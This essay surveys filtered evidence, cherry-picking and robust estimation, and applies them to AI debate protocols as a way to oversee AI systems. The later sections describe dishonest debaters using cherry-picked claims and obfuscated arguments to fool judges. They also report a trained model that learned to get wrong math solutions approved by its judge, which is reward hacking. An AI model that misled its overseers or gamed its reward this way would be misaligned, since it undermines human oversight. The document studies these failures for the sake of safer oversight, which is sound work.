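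### Requirements that no program can meet together

Demski's post describes a Bayesian *listener* who hears a series of statements from a *speaker*. These are the verifier and the proposer. The post makes three assumptions about the listener:

- It has a *rich hypothesis space*, meaning that for every computably enumerable set of statements, it gives some probability to the speaker enumerating that set.
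- It *believes the speaker to be honest*. It distinguishes X from "the speaker claims X at time t", and its credence in X given that claim is 1 whenever the claim has a probability above 0.
- It has *minimally consistent beliefs*. Every statement X has a negation, and the listener's credences in the two add up to at most 1.

Demski concludes that a listener with computable credences cannot satisfy all three.

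A set is computably enumerable if a program can list its members one by one, however slowly, so the first assumption is less demanding than it looks. A speaker that needs a long time to prove a hard theorem can repeat "1 = 1" until it finishes, so the listener can keep up using only hypotheses that are quick to run. The second assumption lets the speaker leave things out but not lie. The third is much weaker than the consistency the trolling theorem required.

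Let H be the hypothesis that the speaker is listing all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The listener has a rich hypothesis space, so it gives H some credence, say 1 in 1,000.
2. H makes definite predictions. If the speaker keeps fulfilling them, and each statement is twice as likely under H as under the rival hypotheses, eleven statements raise the credence in H to about 67%.
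3. Under H, the speaker claims each theorem T at some particular time. The listener is therefore at least 67% confident of that claim, and because it believes the speaker, at least 67% confident of T.
4. If a sentence is refutable, its negation is a theorem and has a credence of at least 67%. By minimal consistency, the sentence itself has a credence of at most 33%.

A program could now separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing the listener's credence in each and comparing it with 1/2. No such program can exist, for the reason given in the proof that a proposer never runs out of theorems.

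A commenter asked why the listener couldn't be wrong about the theorems, and assign a 1% probability to the speaker ever claiming T and 99% to the speaker claiming its negation. Demski replied that this contradicts the listener's credence in H. For a Bayesian, a hypothesis immediately implies all its consequences, including those nobody has worked out.

### What each escape gives up

| Requirement dropped | Example | Cost |
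|---|---|---|
| Rich hypothesis space | Eisenstat's prior | The reasoner never learns how its source behaves |
| Belief in honesty | A listener with no hypothesis of perfect honesty | It doubts in advance claims that it would accept once made |
| Minimal consistency | Logical induction, whose prices can be incoherent on any given day | It may be confident of both a statement and its negation |
| Computability | An idealised reasoner | No program can carry it out |

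Giving up the assumption of honesty is awkward for a verifier that checks proofs, since it has very good reason to believe whatever passes the check. It would have to accept each proof as it arrives while doubting beforehand that everything the proposer will ever prove is true. In the comments, Demski called weakening honesty a radical departure from the usual Bayesian treatment, and found it unsatisfying that an agent built this way could not even suspect that a speaker was perfectly honest.

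Another commenter proposed dropping the requirement that a reasoner's beliefs form a single probability distribution. An *incomplete hypothesis* predicts some things and leaves the rest open. Suppose Bob and Carol take turns asking Alice questions, and each reveals the right answer after Alice has replied. One incomplete hypothesis is that both always reveal the truth, which lets Alice answer any question that either of them has asked before. Another is an exact simulation of Carol, which lets Alice answer Carol's questions as they come up. Alice can learn both hypotheses but cannot combine them, because that would mean answering Bob today with an answer that Carol will reveal only in the distant future.

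### Is the result about filtered evidence?

One reader of the post thought the problem came from requiring the listener to already believe everything the speaker will ever say, not from filtered evidence. The reader considered this requirement too strong whether or not the speaker is honest.

A short argument supports this. Suppose the listener also has a credence in every statement of the form "the speaker will eventually claim S". Once the listener is 67% confident in H, that credence is at least 67% if S is a theorem and at most 33% if it is not. A program that computed these credences could decide what is provable, which is impossible. The argument doesn't assume honesty or consistency.

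Demski's framing makes more sense for a listener whose credences about the speaker concern only particular times. Those credences can all be computable, since the listener can run H for as many steps as it needs. The contradiction appears only when honesty connects the speaker's claims to mathematics. The listener's credence in T must then be at least as high as its credence that the speaker will claim T at any given time, however late. The standard treatment of filtered evidence relies on this connection. Demski conceded that for people already working on logical uncertainty, the post would be better framed as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn.

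On both readings, the difficulty comes from the range of things the proposer might eventually say, and it arises even if the proposer has no bad motives. The difficulty disappears if that range is small. For the twenty digits, there are only 200 possible claims of the form "this digit is a 7", and a listener with enough computing power could check them all.

### Two camps of news sources

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a November 2023 reply to Demski's post, gives a practical example, which the post lacked. News sources fall into two camps, each trying to win the reader over. The reader does not know how reliable any source is, but knows that both camps include some sources that accurately report a filtered version of the same events. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's sources unbelievable.

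Selection and trust can reinforce each other. Suppose that when two camps disagree about a fact, one of them is right 90% of the time, but the reader has no idea which. If the reader checks one disputed fact and finds that camp A was right, their credence that A is the reliable camp rises from 50% to 90%, and their credence in each of A's other disputed claims rises from 50% to 82%. A proposer who could choose which fact the reader checks could therefore strongly influence what the reader believes about the rest.

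The reply goes further and calls rational opinion computationally intractable here. It treats the reader's beliefs as a *Bayesian network*, a set of uncertain quantities linked by probabilities, and cites results that updating such networks is NP-complete, even approximately. So there is probably no fast method that works for all networks, but the network for partisan news may not be one of the hard ones. The simple version above takes only a few lines of arithmetic, even though it has competing camps and large swings of opinion.

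A commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof, and the reply contains neither. Another pointed out that approximate updating is fast if all the beliefs in a network stay away from 0 and 1. The author answered that the trouble comes from having two mutually exclusive belief systems, which may be right but is unproved. The author also repeated Demski's argument that sources may assert mathematical facts, which would make exact updating impossible rather than just slow.

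### Assuming nothing about the rule

A more cautious verifier could refuse to assign probabilities to selection rules and report only what holds under all of them. When the proposer proves the nine digits that are 5 or more, which add up to 60, the other eleven could be anything from all 0s to all 9s, so the total lies between 60 and 159. The verifier cannot narrow this range at either end, because the proposer's rule might be, for instance, to show exactly these nine digits only when all the others are 9s.

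| Digits the proposer proves | Estimate at face value | Interval that every rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| The nine that are 5 or more | 109.5 | 60 to 159 |
| The eleven that are 4 or less | 58.5 | 18 to 99 |
| All twenty | 78 | 78 |

The interval is as safe as proof because it always contains the true sum. Proving a digit d raises the lower end by d and lowers the upper end by 9 − d, so each proof narrows the interval by 9, whichever digit the proposer picks. A proposer can keep the interval wide by withholding proofs, but it cannot make the verifier rule out the true sum.

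This approach gives up nearly everything that made estimates useful. To establish that the sum is no more than 90, even the most helpful proposer has to prove fourteen of the twenty digits. For the sum of 10,000 terms of +1 or −1, the interval after 5,000 positive terms runs from 0 to 10,000, although the verifier's initial estimate was that the sum was probably within 200 of zero. For an unproved statement such as the twin prime conjecture, the verifier would report only that the probability is between 0 and 1, which is no more informative than the "?" of an ordinary proof verifier.

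Evidence can even leave such a verifier with a vaguer opinion than it had before. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, de Cooman and Zaffalon consider a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects it perfectly. One patient's result is missing, and nobody knows why. Results might go missing only when they are positive, or only when they are negative, so the probability that the patient has the disease could be anything from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon accept this as a logical consequence of not knowing why results go missing, and think the only remedy is to learn more about how that happens.

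How much the verifier loses depends on what the proposer is free to do. In *Updating with incomplete observations*, de Cooman and Zaffalon (2014) consider the Monty Hall problem with a contestant who has chosen door 1. They assume that the host must open one of the other doors and that it must be empty, but they make no assumption about how he chooses if both are empty. If he opens door 2, the probability that the prize is behind door 3 is between 1/2 and 1, so switching is never worse than staying. If the host may also open no door, just as a proposer may be able to stay silent, the range is 0 to 1.

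Wide intervals also make decisions hard. De Cooman and Zaffalon give the example of a smoker with an abnormal X-ray. Ordinary updating gives a 65% probability of lung cancer, but their rule returns no diagnosis because, depending on unrecorded facts about the patient, cancer could be about fifteen times as likely as no cancer or only one-ninth as likely.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to calculate both the danger and the cost of avoiding it. A powerful predictor called Omega asks Bob one of two yes-no questions. Each has a 50% chance of "yes", and Bob wins $1.10 for a correct answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. The bet looks favourable, but Omega asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time. Bob therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents per round. Ingrid considers every way Omega might choose the question,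 prepares for the worst, and refuses to bet. Ingrid loses nothing, but would also refuse if Omega chose by tossing a coin, and so miss an average gain of 5 cents.

Ingrid's method comes from *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Diffractor and Vanessa explain in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* how infra-Bayesianism grew out of the incomplete hypotheses described above.

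### Restricting the possible rules

Between a known rule and no assumption at all, a verifier can rule out some of the things a proposer might do. Statisticians face the same problem when they don't know how people came to be in a sample, and several of their methods carry over to the nine high digits:

| What the verifier assumes | Range |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 to 159 |
| The proposer shows every digit at or above some cutoff | 60 to 104 |
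| The first ten digits add up to 37 | 69 to 114 |
| Six of the hidden digits are missing at random | 87 to 132 |
| No digit is over nine times as likely to stay hidden as another | 82 to 137 |
| No digit is over twice as likely to stay hidden as another | 100 to 119 |
| All the hidden digits are missing at random | 109.5 |

The first three ranges bound the sum itself, and the other four bound the verifier's estimate of it. Only the first three contain the true sum, 78. The other four rest on assumptions that are false for this proposer, which hides every digit below 5 and no others.

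The two rows that limit how much more likely one digit is to stay hidden than another use an idea from Aronow and Lee, which Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) develop in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities*. The paper bounds the average mathematics score that Aymara students in Chile would have had if all of them had taken the national university entrance test. The 847 who took it averaged 502. If no student was more than nine times as likely to take the test as any other, the average for all of them lies between 410 and 591. If the scores are also symmetrically distributed, the range narrows to between 426 and 578. The method requires every student to have some chance of taking the test. A proposer that never shows a digit below 5 violates the corresponding condition that every digit has some chance of being shown.

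*Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated under Limited Covariate Support* (2025) describes a similar scale, with random selection at one end and every rule that depends on the outcome at the other. Data can falsify some rules, just as nine high digits rule out a proposer who shows only low ones. But the verifier often cannot determine from the data where on the scale to stop.

For this reason, *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias* (Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues, 2023) avoids assuming a size for the bias. It takes facts about the whole population from other sources, such as a census, and keeps only the explanations of the sample that fit them. In the table, the total for the first ten digits is such a fact. A verifier that got it from a trusted source would know that the six hidden digits among them add up to 9, leaving only five digits free to vary. This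 seems the safest way to narrow the interval, because it doesn't depend on the proposer's behaviour, but the verifier needs a source for the extra fact.

A verifier may also know how part of the evidence went missing. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) treats that part as random and takes the worst case only over the rest of the missing evidence. If a power cut had destroyed six of the hidden digits before the proposer could read them, the verifier could count each of those as 4.5 and let the other five vary.

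The proposer's incentives can justify the cutoff assumption. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models opposed senders who choose what to disclose, and finds that in equilibrium each discloses all of its evidence beyond some cutoff. However, the receiver in that model takes evidence at face value, and a proposer facing a more sceptical verifier might behave differently. The limit of 104 also requires the proposer to have computed all twenty digits, because a digit it never computed could still be a 9.

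### A single answer for the worst case

A verifier that needs one probability instead of a range can choose the one that performs best against the least helpful rule. *Robust Probability Updating* treats this as a game in which the proposer tries to make the verifier's prediction as bad as possible. In the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 6, suppose the verifier's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true number. Its best answer is then the one that was right for a proposer that tosses a coin when the number is 3 or 4, but the verifier no longer needs to know whether the proposer does this. The probabilities it gives to 3 and 4 don't depend on which set the proposer names, so the proposer's choice doesn't affect the penalty.

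Deciding on a policy in advance can have a similar effect. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) notes that the worst-case optimal strategy in the Monty Hall problem is always to switch. Switching wins whenever the first choice was wrong, which happens 2/3 of the time whatever the host's habits. A habit that lowers the chance of winning by switching to 1/2 when he opens door 2 raises it to 1 when he opens door 3.

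These games assume a proposer who wants the verifier to be as badly informed as possible. *Robust Probability Updating* acknowledges that such proposers are rare and that most have other interests, such as making a company look good. The verifier's best answer in these games is still safe against them, but a verifier that knows what the proposer wants can usually do better. In some games, the best answer also depends on how the verifier measures its errors.

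When the same situation recurs, a verifier may be able to learn how much freedom the proposer has without learning to predict its choices. Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options. Each time, an adversary then picks the distribution of outcomes from a set attached to that option. The agent doesn't know these sets at the start. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy gives an algorithm and proves a limit on how far its results fall short of the best it could guarantee if it knew the sets. These hypotheses leave the adversary's choices open, so the agent doesn't have to work out everything the adversary will do, which was the impossible part of Demski's problem. But the guarantee is for the total over many rounds, and a verifier with a single sum to estimate has no earlier rounds to learn from.

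## Does a second proposer with the opposite aim repair the estimate?

A verifier that cannot work out how a proposer selects evidence could add a second proposer with the opposite aim. If one wants a high estimate and the other wants a low one, each has a reason to show what the other leaves out, and the verifier may not need to know how either of them chooses. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei applied this idea to AI in 2018 in a proposal called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. An opponent can undo a lot of cherry-picking, but only if it knows what the first proposer is hiding and can show it about as easily.

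### Two proposers and twenty digits

Suppose both proposers have computed all twenty digits, and each may prove the same number of them. One starts with the largest digits and the other with the smallest. The verifier takes every proof at face value and counts 4.5 for each hidden digit:

| Digits each proposer proves | Only the high side speaks | Only the low side speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
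| 1 | 94.5 | 85.5 | 90 |
| 3 | 102.5 | 76.5 | 89 |
| 5 | 107.5 | 68.5 | 86 |
| 7 | 108.5 | 62.5 | 81 |
| 9 | 109.5 | 59.5 | 79 |

The opposing proposer prevents most of the damage. After three proofs each, the estimate is 89, compared with 102.5 if only the high side presents proofs. But the verifier has seen six of the twenty digits, and its estimate is still 11 too high, hardly better than the 12 it started with. The two 9s and the 8 nearly cancel the three 0s. The sum is low because the digits in between are low, and both proposers leave those until last. Six digits picked at random would leave an average error of about 9. The estimate gets close to 78 only when the verifier has seen nearly enough digits to add them up itself.

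If the proposers can prove as many digits as they like, the estimate becomes exact. Every digit is either above or below 4.5, so one of the two proposers gains by proving it, and between them they reveal all twenty. This result holds even if the verifier is naive, whereas Milgrom's unravelling argument requires a verifier that treats silence with suspicion.

This repair requires both proposers to have done the full computation. Suppose the low side has computed only the first ten digits. It proves the six low digits among them, which add up to 9, and the high side proves all nine high digits, which add up to 60. The verifier counts 4.5 for each of the other five digits and estimates the total at 91.5, which is slightly worse than its estimate before either side proved anything.

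A verifier can also combine an opponent with reasoning about selection. After three proofs each, it knows that every hidden digit lies between 0 and 8. If it counts 4 for each of the fourteen, it gets 82 instead of 89. (Allowing for ties among the 8s and the 0s makes this about 84.)

### When one side's arguments count for more

Equal numbers of proofs gave a balanced result because the digits are spread evenly around 4.5. Christiano and colleagues give an example without this symmetry, a sum in which each term is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Each term is 0 on average, so the verifier's starting estimate of the sum is 0.

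With 10,000 such terms, the standard deviation of the sum is about 141. If each proposer has time for 1,000 proofs, the high side proves a thousand 2s and the low side proves a thousand −1s. The estimate is then 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, about seven standard deviations from where it started. The low side makes the best available reply at every turn, but each of its proofs moves the estimate only half as far as one of the high side's. If they have time to continue, the estimate peaks at about 3,333, when the high side runs out of 2s. The low side then proves the remaining 3,333 or so terms, which brings the estimate back down to the true sum.

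In an infinite series, the high side never runs out. Christiano and colleagues return to their series X, whose xth term is f(x)/xˢ with s between 1/2 and 1, but now let each f(x) be 2 or −1 with the probabilities above. This doubles the variance, but X is still finite with probability 1. The two sides take turns, and each proves its largest remaining term:

1. A third of the terms are positive, so the kth positive term is near position 3k. It adds about 2/(3k)ˢ to the estimate.
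2. Two thirds are negative, so the kth negative term is near position 3k/2. It subtracts about 1/(3k/2)ˢ, which equals 2ˢ/(3k)ˢ.
3. The kth exchange therefore changes the estimate by about (2 − 2ˢ)/(3k)ˢ. This is positive because s is less than 1.
4. The sum of 1/kˢ over all k is infinite, so the estimate grows without limit.

After n exchanges, the verifier has seen nearly every term up to position 1.5n, and those terms add up to roughly X. Between 1.5n and 3n it has seen only the positive terms, which cause the error. For s = 2/3, the error is about 6 after a thousand exchanges, 60 after a million and 600 after a billion, while X is usually within about 5 of zero.

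Allowing the low side two proofs for every one from the high side would fix this example, because both sides would then have covered the same stretch of the series. But the right ratio depends on how large the terms on each side are, and a verifier judging unfamiliar arguments would seldom know that. A verifier that knew both selection rules could also avoid the error, because if the high side has proved all its terms up to position 3n, every hidden term before that point must be −1.

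### Withholding a reply

Some verifiers decide which arguments survive the objections to them, rather than adding up evidence. Suppose argument A is that a program is safe because it passed its tests. Argument B, that the results mean nothing because the test server had a fault that week, defeats A. Argument C, that the tests ran on a different server, defeats B. A verifier that sees all three accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. If nobody mentions C, it accepts B and rejects A.

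A proposer defending A would mention C if it knew about C. If only the proposer defending B knows about C, then C stays hidden and the proposer defending A cannot correct the verdict.

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, study when hiding arguments helps the party that hides them. Their verifier uses a rule called *grounded semantics*. The verifier accepts every argument that has no defeater, rejects every argument those defeat, sets both groups aside and repeats this with the rest. If every remaining argument has a defeater among them, it rejects them all.

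The follow-up by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, gives each party one *focal argument* that it wants the verifier to accept. No party gains by hiding arguments if each party's arguments neither directly nor indirectly defeat that party's focal argument. An indirect defeat is a chain with an odd number of defeats, such as when A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats D. A party that holds A and D, and wants D accepted, loses if everyone reveals everything. If it hides A, then B survives and defeats C, so D is accepted.

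This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the same party also holds a fifth argument that defeats the third, it wins without hiding anything. The exact condition is that no party that would lose under full disclosure could win by withholding arguments, whatever the others reveal. If parties can invent arguments as well as hide them, Rahwan and colleagues' sufficient condition also requires that no argument outside a party's own set directly or indirectly defends its focal argument.

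In their 2008 paper, Rahwan and Larson assumed that each party wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. Under that assumption, a party never gains by hiding arguments if no argument in its set directly or indirectly defeats another in the set. Rahwan and Larson also present this condition as necessary, but to prove necessity they examine only one set of arguments. The four-argument chain is a counterexample. The party with the first and fourth arguments violates the condition, but the verifier accepts exactly one of them whether or not the party hides the first, so the party gains nothing by hiding.

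These results offer little protection against a well-informed proposer. A party has no reason to hide arguments if none of them hurts its case, but a proposer that has searched widely will usually have found some that do. For example, the proposer that computed all twenty digits has eleven proofs that lower the estimate it wants to raise.

### A flaw that neither side can find

An opponent can also fail when it knows the other side is wrong. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach its answer through a short computation, while a version that a human could judge would be far too long to write out. Debates are therefore often recursive. One debater splits its claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The judge sees only one path through a very large argument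 and relies on the opponent to choose subclaims that lead to the flaw.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests of this method with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to exploit them. One exploit was a form of cherry-picking in which every claim was correct but the claims together were misleading. Under the new rules, an opponent could dispute whether the claims together supported the answer.

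They found no fix for *obfuscated arguments*. The dishonest debater builds a long argument with a few false steps, without knowing which ones they are. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot locate the error either, so its best reply is that each step has a small chance of being false. If one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks a step at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time.

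Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, picks a number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these subclaims must be false. An opponent who could reliably tell which one, here and each time the range is split again, could factor the number.

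Barnes and Christiano do not think this argument would fool a judge, because the opponent could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried about physics questions, such as ones about icebergs and balls on strings. For every such question they studied, they could apparently construct a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. One had around thirty claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

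They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the opponent has to do. It no longer has to find the flaw, only to give reasonable probabilities. One AI system, the *prover*, splits claims into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks the subclaim to examine next, a choice that the opponent made in earlier protocols. With d levels of splitting and q subclaims at each level, a debate runs as follows:

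1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability for "yes". A trusted random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns a small reward.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
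4. A random draw picks one of these combinations, and a fixed rule determines whether the current claim would then be true (1) or false (0). The estimator's earlier probability for the claim is subtracted from this result. The prover earns the difference if it answered "too low", the negative of the difference if it answered "too high", and nothing if it answered "about right".
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
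6. At the bottom level, the human judge decides whether the claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover earns in steps 4 and 6. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.9. The claim is true only if both of its subclaims are, and the estimator then gives each subclaim a probability of 0.6, independently of the other. The subclaims imply a probability of 0.36 for the claim, so a prover that answered "too high" earns 0.54 on average, times the current stakes. To avoid such losses, the estimator has to keep its probabilities consistent down to the claims that the judge can check.

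An obfuscated argument no longer works. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into five subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim an 80% chance of being true and the main claim a probability of 0. These probabilities are consistent because the estimator assumes that exactly one subclaim is false. The prover can't tell whether 80% is too high or too low for any particular subclaim, so it gains nothing on average by contesting one.

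### The stability assumption and the theorem

An estimator can exploit the same freedom against an honest prover by spreading small doubts over many true subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need to limit how much small doubts can add up. They call a split *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε.

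For example, suppose the claim is that most of five studies support a drug, and four of them do. At least two of the four would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ = 2. If the claim is that all five steps of a proof are valid, a single error changes the answer, so ρ = 5. ρ never has to be higher than q, because the main answer can change only if the answer to at least one subclaim changes.

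The theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of questions, some prover can answer every subclaim correctly, and that its splits are ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, an honest prover can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- **Soundness.** For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most p/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where p is the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes, at the cost of a larger estimator.

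A prover that often answers wrongly therefore earns less than an honest one could. Soundness does not depend on stability, so a dishonest prover cannot benefit from a fragile argument. But the protocol also rejects a true claim if an honest prover knows only fragile arguments for it.

An estimator that starts with a wrong probability must eventually contradict itself or the judge. Because the stakes rise, the honest prover gains more from catching that contradiction than it lost earlier, and so it wins.

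The soundness result has practical weaknesses. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody has for hard questions. It shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training will find one. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 8 to the power q, so the prover can split a claim into only a few subclaims at a time. The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still be unable to tell who is right in a particular debate.

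Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability using conditional probabilities, while the corrected one uses the probability of error for each subclaim separately.

### Does the assumption exclude the unequal sum?

The theorem does not cover the infinite series with terms of 2 and −1, whether or not the series is stable. The protocol needs a finite argument that ends in claims the judge can check, and no finite set of terms determines X.

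The sum of 10,000 such terms does fit. The prover has to split a claim about the total into subclaims that together imply it, such as one subtotal for the first half and another for the second. Every term is then part of some subclaim, so the prover can no longer mislead by showing only the 2s. The estimator gives probabilities for whole subtotals, so it does not have to match each 2 with a −1, and the imbalance between the two sides disappears.

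But an honest prover gains little. Its argument for a total depends on both subtotals being right, so ρ = 2, the highest possible value for two subclaims. Reaching single terms takes about d = 14 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates before it gets a useful signal. Here that is about 16,000 debates, more than the number of terms. The assumption therefore allows this sum, but it makes debating the exact total about as much work as computing it.

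They suggest that future protocols might treat precise and imprecise claims differently. Debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

### One adviser or two: experiments with people

Experiments on debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. These experiments do not isolate cherry-picking, because the advisers can also say false things, so a second adviser might help by exposing errors as well as omissions.

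*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges advised by a single AI were less accurate when the AI was stronger, because they agreed with it more often.

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it, before and after hearing from one AI adviser or two opposed ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people across five conditions. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the advisers, and in the debates each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment with AI judges:

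| Study | Judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |

In both human experiments, people became more accurate after a debate and slightly less accurate after hearing one adviser. The COVID-19 result is cleaner because both groups started at about the same accuracy. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may be a return toward 50%. The percentages imply groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the final gap of nine points could easily be due to chance.

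Combining several people's answers helped more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy.

### When an AI judge benefits from a critic

Results for AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, when no beliefs had been planted in the judge beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy declined both after debate and after hearing one adviser, but only the decline after hearing one adviser was statistically significant.

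The same split appeared in 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Akbir Khan and others found gains from debate when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and others found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from the debaters passing on information the judge lacked.

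Elasky and colleagues gave the judge full access to the problem and the proposed answer. They tested five pairings of a stronger model as debater and a weaker one as judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles. Adding a critic improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and made no significant difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

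The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Their critic was free to agree with the answer, so it was an independent checker rather than an opponent with a fixed aim. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, which suggests the judge benefited from the independent check and not from the exchange that followed.

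During training, debaters can learn what persuades a particular judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong solutions approved, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before falling. With a critic whose reward rose as the solver's fell, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

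In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. As in the sum of 2s and −1s, one side's turns moved the verdict further than the other's, although here the cause was the judge's bias. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words restored the balance. Kenton and colleagues note that such limits can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated error clearly enough for the judge to follow.

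## What would an adversarially robust estimator have to do, and does any candidate do it?

Debate protects a naive verifier only if an opponent can find what the first proposer left out. Another approach is to design the estimator so that, once it has one good argument, selected arguments can't move its estimate far. This is the main goal of the 2022 paper by Christiano and colleagues, but nobody has yet found an estimator that achieves it in general.

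### A condition for robustness

Write E(X | S) for the estimate of a quantity X after the estimator has received the set of arguments S. If a convincing informal argument supports the value μ for X, the condition is:

There is an argument π such that, for every set S that contains π, E(X | S) ≈ μ.

Here π is a formal version of the informal argument, and the rest of S can be anything.

The honest side has to produce π first, and that one argument must then withstand whatever anyone adds. If the misleading set came first, the honest side would only need a new reply to each one. The infinite series whose estimate swings forever meets this weaker requirement, and an estimator that always sided with the longest argument could meet it too.

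For the sum of twenty digits, proving all twenty values satisfies the condition with μ = 78, but that is the full computation. The short argument is that twenty digits averaging 4.5 should add up to 90. Selected digits can move this estimate down to 58.5 or up to 109.5, so the argument satisfies the condition only if "close" means within 31.5.

### Why SHA-256 and twin primes are good tests

The tolerance depends on how much the estimate should change in response to further valid arguments. For SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random, a shift of 2⁻¹²⁸ would be very surprising. If we treat its outputs as independent, the probability that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Computing one output that is not all zeros lowers this probability by roughly 2⁻²⁵⁷. A proposer would need about 2¹²⁹ such computations to lower it by 2⁻¹²⁸, far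 more than anyone could perform, so a shift of that size would have to come from an unknown pattern in the function.

Taken literally, the condition lets an adversary add any number of arguments, so it fails even here. A proposer could compute every output and show only those that are not all zeros, driving a deductive estimate close to 0 even if some input does produce all zeros. The condition therefore needs some limit on computation, but Christiano and colleagues do not specify one.

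For the number of twin primes up to N, the tolerance allows any correction that becomes negligible compared with the estimate as N grows. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that all larger corrections are already known, so a new one would contradict it.

These examples are useful because nobody has a definition of a spurious argument. Experts have looked hard for reasons to revise both estimates, so an argument that changes either one by a large amount is probably spurious, and an estimator that accepts it is probably flawed.

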